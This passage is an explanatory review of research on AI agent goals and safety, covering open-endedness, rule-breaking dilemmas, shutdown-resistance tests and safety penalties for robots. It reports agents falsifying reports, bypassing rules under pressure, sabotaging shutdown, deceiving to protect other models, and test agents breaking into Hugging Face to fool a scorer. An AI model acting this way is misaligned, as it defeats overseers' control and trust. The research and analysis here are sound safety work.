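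However, the score doesn't stop the robot from choosing a harmful goal. Opening the gas tap could score as well as opening the jar. Another worry is the last row of the table, where a robot that overrates its knife skills avoids the practice that would correct it. Gershman sees the same pattern in people who put off medical tests that might bring bad news. He says the idea is not yet a practical algorithm. One obstacle is that V̂ is already the agent's best estimate of V, so the agent must somehow learn to predict where its own estimates are too low.

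Language models can make up goals in plain words, without any reward. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, tools for reading and writing files and told it to be curious. In each run it proposed a task, wrote and ran code to solve it, and saved notes to a file that it could read in the next run. Without instructions, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that tested for perfect or square numbers. These are common exercises in the text such models learn from.

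The agent solved its own tasks very well but chose them badly. When it forgot to note that it had finished a task, it set itself the same task again. Asking it to save the task, the action and the outcome together gave the most variety. When a user asked for something more novel, it complied in the next run, but the effect soon wore off because it had not saved the request. A kitchen robot built this way would retain a correction only if it decided to write it down. Nachkov and colleagues report observations, not measurements, of one small model, and models with far better memory and planning have appeared since, so their results are weak evidence of what a current model would choose.

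### Control against creativity

The jar-opening robot and the calculator-writing agent were harmless, but their designers had not chosen either goal. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) separates three levels at which such a system can go wrong. The ideal objective is what the designer hopes for, which nearly always includes doing no harm. The explicit incentive is the pressure the designer programs into the system. The agent's own incentives are the goals the resulting agent ends up pursuing.

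For the kitchen robot, the ideal might be a capable and considerate housekeeper, the explicit incentive might be a reward for learning progress, and the agent's own incentive might be a liking for sealed containers. In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal, such as a higher score for a fuller pantry. In open-ended search, it is more like a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to an economic regulator, who sets rules and incentives without choosing the products.

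Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, which they treat as if its ideal objective had been beneficial intelligence. Evolution's explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce, but people came to want other things, which Langosco and colleagues compared to goal misgeneralisation. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that this divergence also let people care about justice, art and knowledge, which ruthless maximisers of offspring would have discarded. On this view, an agent that develops goals beyond its explicit incentive might be better than one that pursues only that incentive.

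Evolution is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the people who judge that it turned out well are using values it gave them, and many other species would have reason to disagree. Ecoffet and colleagues are themselves cautious, noting that the outlook would be better if moral truths exist and intelligent agents tend to discover them, which philosophers dispute. They also cite mixed evidence on whether anyone can steer such processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but the cane toads that Australians released to control a pest failed to do so and spread across the country.

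The paper makes few firm recommendations and mostly proposes experiments. Researchers could run an open-ended system for a while, split it into copies that differ only in their random numbers, and measure how far the copies diverge. If the copies stay similar, designers may be able to predict the outcome. Researchers could also have a system find as many new behaviours as it can without ever crashing into a wall. This is hard because an agent usually learns that a behaviour is dangerous by trying it.

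### Why a safety check can expire

Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, made the idea of open-endedness precise. A system turns out a series of products, such as designs, programs or skills. An observer studies them and tries to predict later ones. Write loss(t, u) for the average error when someone who has seen everything up to time t predicts the product that appears at time u. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

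Novelty: for every t and every later u, there is a still later v with loss(t, v) > loss(t, u).

Learnability: for all t < u < v, loss(u, v) < loss(t, v).

The novelty condition requires that the series always go on to produce something harder to predict, and the learnability condition requires that seeing more of the series always help the observer predict what comes later. Static on a television fails the novelty condition, because once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, later patterns are no harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. Open-endedness also depends on the observer, so a series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from them.

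Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, apply these definitions to safety. Let R(t, u) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from the product at time u. The product passes the check if R(t, u) is no greater than some limit ε. The check fails to cover the future if, for some t < u < v:

R(t, u) ≤ ε and R(t, v) > ε

A kitchen robot's first hundred routines might all pass, for instance, and a later one involve bleach.

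Novelty and learnability are definitions, which a particular robot may or may not satisfy. If it does, it follows that for any given product, some later one will be harder to foresee. Sheth and colleagues restate this in terms of probability, assuming that a lower loss means a higher predicted probability. That is true of single predictions under the usual measures of loss, but it can fail for averages. Suppose the observer always gives one product a probability of 0.5, and gives a later product 0.99 half the time and 0.1 the other half. The later product has both a higher average loss (1.16 against 0.69, using natural logarithms) and a higher average probability (0.545 against 0.5). The claim about loss still holds, and it is enough to show that the future gets harder to predict.

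The definitions imply nothing about harm. A robot that kept inventing stranger soups could be novel and learnable forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues say that novelty and learnability alone are not enough for them to derive a version of the formula that measures alignment with human values. The formulas describe how a check could fail, but not how often it will. The formula above also describes a milder problem than the real worry, which is a product that looks safe at time t but isn't. The formula uses the observer's knowledge at time t for both products, so an observer who thought far enough ahead would have foreseen the danger.

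If an engineer tests 300 routines chosen at random and finds no dangerous one, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred are dangerous. But this holds only for routines from the same source as those she tested. An open-ended robot keeps changing the source, so her result applies less to each new month's routines. Continued observation helps somewhat because the robot's behavior is learnable, so an engineer who keeps watching will predict it better than one who stopped at the first test. Sheth and colleagues therefore recommend continuous evaluation and limits on how much each product may differ from the last.

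They also argue that no system can maximize speed, novelty and safety at once, which they present as a structural fact but do not prove. For early signs of trouble, they cite reports of agents that deleted a user's emails or rewrote their own instructions, though they note that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use. They accept the objection that open-ended methods can make AI safer, for example by inventing attacks that reveal a model's weaknesses, but reply that the same inventiveness can produce failures nobody has tested for.

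Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness partly by whether people can learn from what a system produces. If its products become too complex for that, the system is no longer open-ended for those people, even if it keeps inventing. Hughes and colleagues therefore regard keeping people informed as a minimum requirement for a useful system as well as a safe one.

### Purposes that hold in every kitchen

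A robot guided only by curiosity may spend months learning skills that nobody needs. *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) proposes using purposes to direct the robot's exploration. A purpose is what people want a robot to learn, do or avoid in any setting, and a goal is a particular state that serves the purpose in one setting. For example, the purpose of keeping a family supplied with food might lead to the goal of having rice on the second shelf in their flat, or milk in a cool box in a holiday cottage. Purposes that the designer hard-wires, such as keeping the battery charged, are called needs, and those that the robot learns are called missions. The robot is aligned when its goals and the family's correspond to the same states of the world.

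The framework splits the problem into four parts:

- Alignment means getting the family's purpose into the robot. The designer can hard-wire it, the family can explain it in words, or the robot can infer it from examples of states they like.
- Arbitration means deciding between purposes that compete, such as shopping and charging.
- Grounding means finding goals that serve the purpose in the kitchen at hand.
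- Competence means learning the skills to reach those goals.

Baldassarre and colleagues score competence differently for two kinds of request. If the family just wants a meal, one reliable dish is enough. If they ask the robot to learn to cook so that they can choose dishes later, its score should be its average success rate across all the dishes. A robot that succeeds every time with one dish, 80% of the time with another, 60% with a third and never with a fourth would score 1 on the first request and 0.6 on the second.

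For arbitration, they suggest giving each purpose a priority π and adding up the results:

U = π₁U₁ + π₂U₂ + …

The user changes the balance between purposes by adjusting their priorities and leaving the scores within each purpose alone, much as LeCun's configurator reweights fixed drives. In their example, a robot has a mission to visit a person during the day, with a priority of 10, and a need to charge its battery, with a priority of 2. The robot charges only when charging scores more than five times as high as a visit, so it risks a flat battery. It also sometimes disturbs the person's sleep at night. The user lowers the mission's priority to 5, so that charging needs to score only two and a half times as high as a visit, and adds a negative score for visits at night, which stops the robot from waking the person.

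The eight trials in this example are imaginary. The paper presents a theory and reports no experiments on a robot or in simulation. Other researchers have tested parts of the theory, and Voyager and similar systems show that agents can find goals in a new setting and learn the skills to reach them. The paper does not test whether a robot can correctly infer a family's purpose, apply it in an unfamiliar kitchen and choose the goals the family would have chosen.

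A purpose that stays constant across settings, such as "do not harm living beings", could protect animals the designer never thought to list. But a robot that has understood "keep the family supplied" as "keep the shelves full" will overfill the shelves in every home it enters. The user in the example could correct the robot because its mistakes were small and she noticed them. The framework also lets a robot create its own missions to support its existing ones, each with its own score. A robot could keep pursuing such a mission after it stops being useful, as happened with key-collecting in the maze experiment, so designers would need a way to delete it.

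### Settling for bounded alignment

Some researchers doubt that any framework will fully align such agents. Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues that people should aim for bounded alignment, in which an agent's behaviour is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal" for almost everyone it affects. He took the name from bounded rationality, the idea that real decision-makers look for answers that are good enough. He would expect no more of an artificial agent than of a well-behaved person or a trained animal.

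Minai contrasts safety attributes, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, with performance attributes, such as autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning. Like Wiener, he thinks the two sets conflict. An agent that can work out its own sub-goals could also deceive and disobey, and if it keeps learning, it could lose the good behaviour it started with. He concludes that perfect alignment is impossible in principle for an agent with general intelligence.

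The argument shows that a useful agent would be able to misbehave, but not that it would. An accountant may know how to falsify the books and never do it. Minai's stronger point is that nobody can guarantee how a system will behave if it keeps learning in unforeseen situations. He also overstates how many attributes a useful agent needs. He says that even a robot waiter would be worse than useless without all thirteen of his performance attributes, which include introspection, imagination and exceptional capabilities beyond those of humans. The kitchen robot could keep a pantry stocked with far fewer.

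His remedies are also untested. He wants agents to resemble animals closely enough that people and machines can understand each other's motives, and to have some built-in traits that make them easier to correct. He would teach the agents values in stages from the start of training, as parents teach children, instead of correcting a finished model.

"Almost always acceptable" is also a looser standard for machines than it sounds. A robot that takes 1,000 actions a day, 99.99% of them acceptable, does something unacceptable every ten days. A million such robots would do so 100,000 times a day. A spilt bag of rice and a kitchen fire count equally under the definition, so a designer would have to add limits on how bad the exceptions may be. People tolerate occasional bad behaviour from one another partly because one person can do only limited harm before others step in. Minai expects artificial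 agents to think faster than people and to copy their minds easily, so the comparison with a well-behaved person is much less reassuring.

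## What present-day agents do when a goal meets an obstacle

Researchers study what a language-model agent is pursuing by putting obstacles in its way and watching what it does. Suppose a family tells the kitchen robot to have rice in the pantry by Friday and to buy only from the corner shop, but the shop is closed, so the robot buys the rice elsewhere. It may have formed a sub-goal of bypassing the rule because the rule kept it from getting the rice. The family may not have made clear which instruction took priority. The robot may have lost the rule from its memory along the way. Or training may have rewarded it for bringing food home from any shop, leaving it with a habit of doing so. Each explanation requires a different fix, and several can be true at once.

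### Agents told to put one party first

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 16 invented dilemmas from coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance. Breaking a rule served a company or sponsor in half of the dilemmas and saved the agent from a reset or shutdown in the rest. In one dilemma, the agent managed an investment fund that had lost 6.12%, and reporting any loss above 5% would trigger a wipe of the agent's memory. Each agent had three tools for dealing with the problem honestly and three for breaking the rules, and another language model simulated the results of its actions. Each model faced each dilemma 25 times. The researchers counted how many runs ended in the final rule-breaking step, such as filing a false report, and checked whether the agent prepared for it first, for instance by silencing an alarm.

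| Model | Runs ending in a violation | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.4% | 11.3% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.7% | 31.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o | 66.0% | 32.8% | 33.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.6% | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.6% | 21.6% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.4% | 36.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 60.2% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.9% | 68.8% | 25.1% |
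| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 94.4% | 60.9% | 33.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98.2% | 22.0% | 76.2% |

Agents broke the rules about as often when their own survival was at stake (72.8% of runs) as when somebody else's interests were (75.4%).

Much of this is due to the instructions. The standard prompt told the agent to satisfy a named party's interests unconditionally, even if that meant bypassing restrictions, so an agent that broke a rule was following its instructions. When the researchers softened the prompt in follow-up tests on Qwen3-235B, asking the agent only to create value for the same party, the violation rate fell from 70.3% to 44.2%. But 44.2% is still high, and all ten models faced the same dilemmas under the same kind of prompt, so the spread in their violation rates, from 22.4% to 98.2%, must come from the models, most likely from their training. GPT-5.1, for example, refused to recommend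 a knee replacement for a patient with very mild arthritis, although its instructions favoured surgery.

The follow-up tests changed other conditions too. When the simulated system gave only mild warnings, 98.7% of runs ended in a violation. When it blocked violations, the agent still tried one in 64.1% of runs. Telling the agent that it would be responsible, and might be audited or terminated, lowered the rate to 57.6%, while telling it that the user was responsible raised the rate to 76.9%.

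All these effects were in the same direction in an earlier set of tests, but some other results conflicted between the two sets. Asking the agent to maximise overall welfare raised the rate to 98.7% in one set and lowered it from 79.7% to 56.8% in the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that the strictness of the system's feedback explains this reversal. The reversal may also be partly noise, because nominally identical conditions gave 70.3% in one set and 90.8% in the other.

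### Rules that leave no way to succeed

The agents that Jiang and Tang (2026) studied in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* had no such permission to bypass restrictions. The researchers adapted standard tests of travel planning, web browsing and tool use, added a medical scenario, and wrote tasks in which a strict rule blocked the easiest or only way to succeed. In one task, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After trying every rail route, the agent wrote that it had to put the arrival first and would book a flight "as an exception". When the researchers removed the urgency, the agent instead explained that no permitted route existed.

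| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

GPT-4o therefore broke 45.5% of the rules, up from 28.9%. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents give up safety to succeed. GPT-4o fits that description, but Gemini 2.5 Pro broke more rules and reached fewer goals. Their measure of success also counts a well-explained refusal of an impossible task, so it can't show by itself what GPT-4o gained from breaking rules. The Tokyo transcript is better evidence of a sub-goal, because the agent mentioned the strict policy just before breaking it.

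Some other failures look more like lost instructions. Jiang and Tang think Qwen3-8B mostly forgot its rules in long tasks. In a preliminary study, agents also followed fewer rules when the task ran past fifty steps or the tools became unreliable, without any deliberate conflict between rule and goal. Outside the laboratory, an agent deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction. The natural fix is to keep the rule in the agent's context at every step, since an agent that has lost a rule hasn't decided to override it.

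Stating the rules prominently and repeatedly did not help GPT-4o, whose rule-keeping still fell by 17.2 percentage points under pressure, compared with 16.6 before. Asking it to criticise its own plan first made the fall slightly larger, at 18.0 points. Shielding the planning part of the agent from urgent messages and failed attempts worked better, cutting the fall to 14.6 points for GPT-4o and from 22.4 to 12.5 for Gemini. Jiang and Tang therefore favour changing the agent's structure over changing its prompt. But repeating the rules worked better for Qwen3-32B, which kept 40.9% of them under pressure, compared with 35.4% when it was shielded. All five models tested are well behind current ones.

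A later paper from the same group, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, has the same table of results, so it is not independent evidence. It does add a formula for when an agent would break a rule. In simplified notation, the agent picks the action a with the lowest loss:

L(a) = P × p(a) + λ × v(a)

Here p(a) is the agent's estimate of the chance that action a will fail to reach the goal, and v(a) is 1 if the action breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. λ is the penalty for breaking a rule. P is the pressure, which is higher when more work remains, when time or money is running out, and when the user is more insistent.

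Suppose the kitchen robot estimates a 90% chance of failing if it keeps to the corner shop and a 10% chance if it goes elsewhere, and λ is 2. The expected penalty is 0.9P for obeying and 0.1P + 2 for disobeying, so the robot disobeys once P exceeds 2.5. Jiang and colleagues give a simpler condition, P > λ, which applies only when obeying is certain to fail and disobeying is certain to succeed.

They offer the formula as a conceptual aid, not for calculation. The guardrail is only one term in a sum, so enough pressure will outweigh it. But the formula also suggests a remedy. The agent breaks the rule because it counts an honest refusal as a failure. If training counted a well-explained refusal of an impossible task as a success, p would be 0 for refusing, and no amount of pressure would favour the violation. Designers would then have to make sure that the agent didn't refuse ordinary shopping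 tasks by calling them impossible.

### An instruction to shut down

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models would resist being shut down mid-task. It gave models maths problems to solve and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut the machine down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown so that they could finish. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that some interfered up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Oddly, models were less likely to obey that instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, the part of the input that developers use for standing instructions.

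For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the test and varied the instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately, so a model failed even if it only tried to save its answers first. With no advance warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs. It complied in 84% when the instructions told it to allow a shutdown, and in all 1,000 runs when they also said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. It also complied in all 1,000 runs in which the team told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with the same wording. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

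These results count heavily against a strong desire to survive, which should have made the model resist when it faced deletion. According to ScienceAlert, Palisade's engineers had thought a drive to finish the task was more likely. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that exact situation is probably below about 0.3%, but Google DeepMind doesn't claim that the wording would work elsewhere. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance but didn't end it, and they also worked less well in Google DeepMind's version of the test.

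The team attributes the behavior to ambiguous instructions. A commenter on the write-up objected that this misses the point. In his view, the models inferred that staying on would help with the task but gave more weight to explicit instructions than to that inference. Developers can't write an explicit instruction for every harmful sub-goal an agent might infer, and he expects longer training on long tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning. One of the investigators replied that the results show only a narrow version of this reasoning, in which a model avoids shutdown because of one unfinished task, and give no sign of a general tendency, learned in training, to stay on whenever possible.

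Both explanations can be right, because ambiguity explains why the models put the maths ahead of the shutdown, while the sub-goal explains why this led them to tamper with an off switch. Some models may also have treated the whole task as a puzzle. Without a warning, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply. With a warning, it did so in 89% of such runs.

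An urge to finish the task can't explain every case. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper from the University of California campuses at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, in which seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, received a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to protect the other model, with methods that included deception and disabling the shutdown. Finishing the task would have meant letting the shutdown happen, so a tendency to side with other models, picked up somewhere in training, fits the result better, although nobody has traced where such a tendency would come from.

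### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

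The test gave each agent a piece of software to attack through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be beaten that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 ended up sharing an unauthorised message board. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had an impossible task. About 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

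The agents had worked out the correct answers and could have passed the test by submitting them. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and fail anyone who had got the answers in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents set out to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to fool it, and thought Hugging Face might hold clues. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in gaining wider access or shared resources. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them.

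This is the clearest case here of agents forming their own sub-goals. To pass the test, they needed a convincing record. Producing one seemed to require knowing about the scorer, and learning about the scorer seemed to require access to another company's computers. Nobody had asked for any step after the first. Yet many agents joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help, hoping to find something useful. They resembled the agent in the maze that kept collecting keys after it had enough for every chest.

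Ambiguity explains much less here than in the shutdown tests. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and said that any other approach would fail. Agents often recognised that they were going too far. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." They hadn't forgotten the instruction either, because they discussed it at length. Requests from other agents complicate this, since an agent that received an assignment on the board may have taken it for a legitimate order.

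Training may have encouraged that response. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, and OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Many agents helped one another to their own disadvantage. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances on their own task, and one with a large budget left agreed to end its run early, reasoning that the sacrifice was "rational". An agent that cared only about its own score or survival would have had little reason to volunteer. One possible explanation is Bostrom's point that a program with many copies may not need to protect any one of them. Another is a simple habit of cooperating. The investigation did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

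The investigation has other weak points. OpenAI set its scope and could remove confidential information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They couldn't run the research model themselves. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

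### LeCun's reply

LeCun told *Fortune* in October that he had "zero concerns" about incidents like this one. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him from the interview: "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." LeCun blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

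LeCun has a good case on prevention. Days before the attack, OpenAI had paused some tests after heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal system. Less than a day after it restarted its experiments, agents were leaving each other messages again. Better isolation would have kept the agents away from one another and from Hugging Face, whatever their goals. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their findings neither confirm nor contradict LeCun's opinion of them.

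LeCun's claim that the agents did what they were asked is true only in the sense that they pursued a passing score, which was what the test measured. Their instructions limited how they could earn that score, and they knowingly went beyond those limits. If "asked" refers to the score, LeCun is describing specification gaming, which a tighter sandbox would contain but not fix. An agent doing useful work on the internet has no sandbox around it. His remark is also hard to reconcile with two of his own proposals. He wants machines that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails, and these agents were trying to complete such an objective when they broke in. He also wants engineers to make AI safe by trial and error in closed test environments, which works only if the environments stay closed.

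### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can test for ambiguity by rewriting the instructions and watching whether the behaviour stops. In the shutdown test it stopped completely, and in the dilemmas it became less common. They can test for a sub-goal by making it useless. An agent that resists shutdown only to finish its maths should stop resisting once the maths is done, and all three models did. No one has published the matching test for the Hugging Face attack. That test would give the same agents only solvable tasks, or tell them truthfully how the scorer works. If they still looked for a way into other companies' computers, a habit would be the better explanation.

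The written reasoning of the agent on the way to Tokyo shows that it hadn't forgotten the ban on flying. It is weaker evidence of why the agent broke the ban, since a model can write a plausible justification that had little to do with its choice. Jiang and Tang scored such justifications from 0 to 5. GPT-4o received the highest score, 4.6, but it was also the judge.

These cases also can't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The dilemmas and the Tokyo trip were designed to make a goal conflict with a rule. At Hugging Face, more than 90% of the agents that had been active on the board for several hours before the attack joined the attack, but the agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched. Most of the others may have behaved well, or they may never have found the board.

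The role of training is the hardest to establish from outside, because only the developer has the earlier versions of a model. OpenAI could give the same impossible tasks to versions saved at different stages of training. If the early versions reported that they were stuck and the later ones searched for the scorer, the habit would have come from the training in between, and OpenAI could check that training for what rewarded it.

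## Prohibitions, constraints and penalties for side effects

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read and discussed the rule against doing so, but that rule was only a sentence in a prompt. Designers can also build restrictions into an agent's objective or its controls by subtracting points for harm, limiting the expected harm from its actions, or blocking dangerous actions before the agent carries them out.

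### A penalty, a budget and a filter

Suppose the kitchen robot can carry a pan of hot soup to the table. The trip is worth 10 points, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the robot will scald someone on the way. If the designer subtracts 500 points for a scalding, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 500 = 5, so the trip is still worth 5 points and the robot goes. If she subtracts 2,000, the expected penalty is 20, so the robot leaves the soup on the stove. The break-even point is 1,000 points, where the expected penalty equals the value of the trip.

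A rule of zero risk also prevents the robot from making the soup, or doing almost anything else. Closing a drawer, for example, might have a one-in-a-million chance of trapping a child's finger. With a penalty of 2,000 points, that risk reduces the robot's expected score by only 0.002 points, so it closes the drawer. A zero-risk rule would make it leave the drawer open, where someone could walk into it.

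A large enough gain outweighs the penalty, as with guardrail terms in LeCun's design. If the family came to value the soup at 30 points, the robot would carry it even with a penalty of 2,000. With a penalty of 500, it would carry soup every day, and the chance of at least one scalding in a year would be 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97 per cent.

A budget limits the expected harm directly. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, and Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, write it as:

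maximise over π: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to: E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, E is the average over possible outcomes, r is the reward for the task, c is the harm at each step and d is the budget.

Suppose the budget is 0.05 expected scaldings a year, and ignore the discounting. Carrying five pans of soup would use all of it. Boiling the kettle is worth 4 points and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scalding someone, so it earns 4,000 points per expected scalding, compared with 1,000 for soup. If the family wants 20 kettles a year, the robot boils all of them, which uses 0.02 of the 0.05, and carries three pans of soup with the rest. It would do the same if soup were worth three times as much.

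Training algorithms usually turn the budget back into a penalty. They subtract λ points per unit of harm, raising λ when average harm is above the budget and lowering it when average harm is below. In the example, λ would settle at 1,000, the penalty at which another pan of soup is no longer worth carrying. The designer therefore chooses how much harm to allow and training finds the penalty, but she still has to define what counts as harm.

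The budget limits only the average across runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, notes that neither of two standard algorithms for this problem guarantees safety on any single run, and that sampling errors can push even the average over the limit. Twenty robots that each keep to a budget of 0.05 scaldings a year could still scald an average of one person a year between them.

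A hard filter is a separate program that checks each action just before the robot carries it out, and blocks or alters the dangerous ones. *VLSA* (2025), which proposes a filter for robot arms, argues that training treats safety as a soft objective, so the robot's behaviour still depends on the probabilistic output of a model. The filter enforces explicit physical limits instead. However, a filter that judges actions one at a time can miss risks that add up. If it blocks any action with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of a scalding, it blocks the soup, however valuable the soup is, but allows any number of kettles because each one is below the limit.

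### Tests on trained robots

*SafeDojo* (2026) compared these methods on a simulated robot arm that had to move objects without touching nearby obstacles. Every method started from the same model, trained on collision-free demonstrations.

| Method | Task completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| Starting model with a hard filter | 32.4% | 28.5% |
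| Further training on task reward alone | 54.1% | 39.9% |
| Constrained training (SafeVLA) | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| Constrained training in a world model (SafeDojo) | 64.5% | 53.3% |

With the filter, about 88 per cent of the arm's successes involved no collision, compared with 75 per cent for the starting model. But the arm completed so many fewer tasks that it had fewer collision-free successes overall. Constrained training improved both figures, partly because a collision in these tasks can loosen the arm's grip or knock the object out of place. Safety and success won't always improve together. For example, a robot that takes a delivery from the neighbour's porch does harm without making its own task harder.

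SafeDojo's advantage over SafeVLA almost vanished when the obstacles were in places not used in training. It had clean successes in 49.6 per cent of runs, and SafeVLA in 49.5 per cent. SafeDojo also stayed within its cost limit only according to its own predictions, which averaged 0.101 against a limit of 0.2, yet in about 11 of every 100 runs with familiar obstacles the arm completed the task but hit something. *SafeDojo* warns that the predicted cost doesn't show that a deployed robot would stay within the limit.

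The penalty's starting weight also mattered, even though training adjusted it. On one task, the arm succeeded 46 per cent of the time with a starting weight of 0.1, 74 per cent with 0.2 and 36 per cent with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which left little time to correct a poor starting weight.

Tayal and Nambi found that it helps to apply the restriction only where it is needed. They trained a safety critic to estimate the worst safety margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from now on:

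V(s) = max over π of the smallest γᵗℓ(s[t])

Here ℓ is the margin at each step, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the minimum safe distance. The robot is trained only on the task while the critic predicts that it can stay safe, and only on getting back to safety when the critic predicts that it can't. The kitchen robot would learn to carry soup quickly through an empty room and to back away when a child ran in.

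On a simulated navigation task, this method reached the goal without any violation in 54 per cent of runs. When Tayal and Nambi used the same critic as an ordinary penalty in every state, only 33 per cent of runs succeeded, and the accumulated safety cost was slightly higher. When they replaced the graded margin with a simple signal for whether the robot had collided, the safety cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8, but success fell to 31 per cent because the restriction took effect too early. Even in the best of their five simulated settings, about a third of runs missed the goal or broke a safety rule, so the method improves the trade-off between success and safety but does not guarantee safety.

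### Penalties that need no list of harms

In all these methods, somebody has to say what counts as harm. The designer of the kitchen robot might list scalds and collisions but forget the neighbour's porch. A broad purpose such as "do not harm living beings" covers more, but the robot then has to recognise harm. Some researchers have instead tried to penalise side effects in general by measuring how much an agent changes the world.

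Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as:

r(s[t], a[t]) − β × d(s[t+1]; s′[t+1])

Here s′ is a baseline, the state the world would otherwise be in, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β is the weight. They illustrate the aim with a vase and an omelette. A robot crossing a room should go around the vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Neither the vase nor the eggs can be unbroken, so a strict ban on irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it. With a penalty, a large reward can justify breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds can't justify breaking the vase.

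Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × sum over all N states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from state s to state x and 0 if it can't. (A version with discounting also accounts for how long it takes.) Suppose a kitchen has two vases, each whole or broken, and a chair with two possible positions, which makes eight states. With both vases whole, the robot can reach all eight. After it breaks one vase it can reach only four, so the penalty, which is the fraction of states it can no longer reach, is 4/8 = 0.5. After it breaks both it can reach two, and the penalty is 0.75. Moving the chair adds no penalty because the robot can move it back. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking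 one vase or a hundred, so after the first vase it gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking the others.

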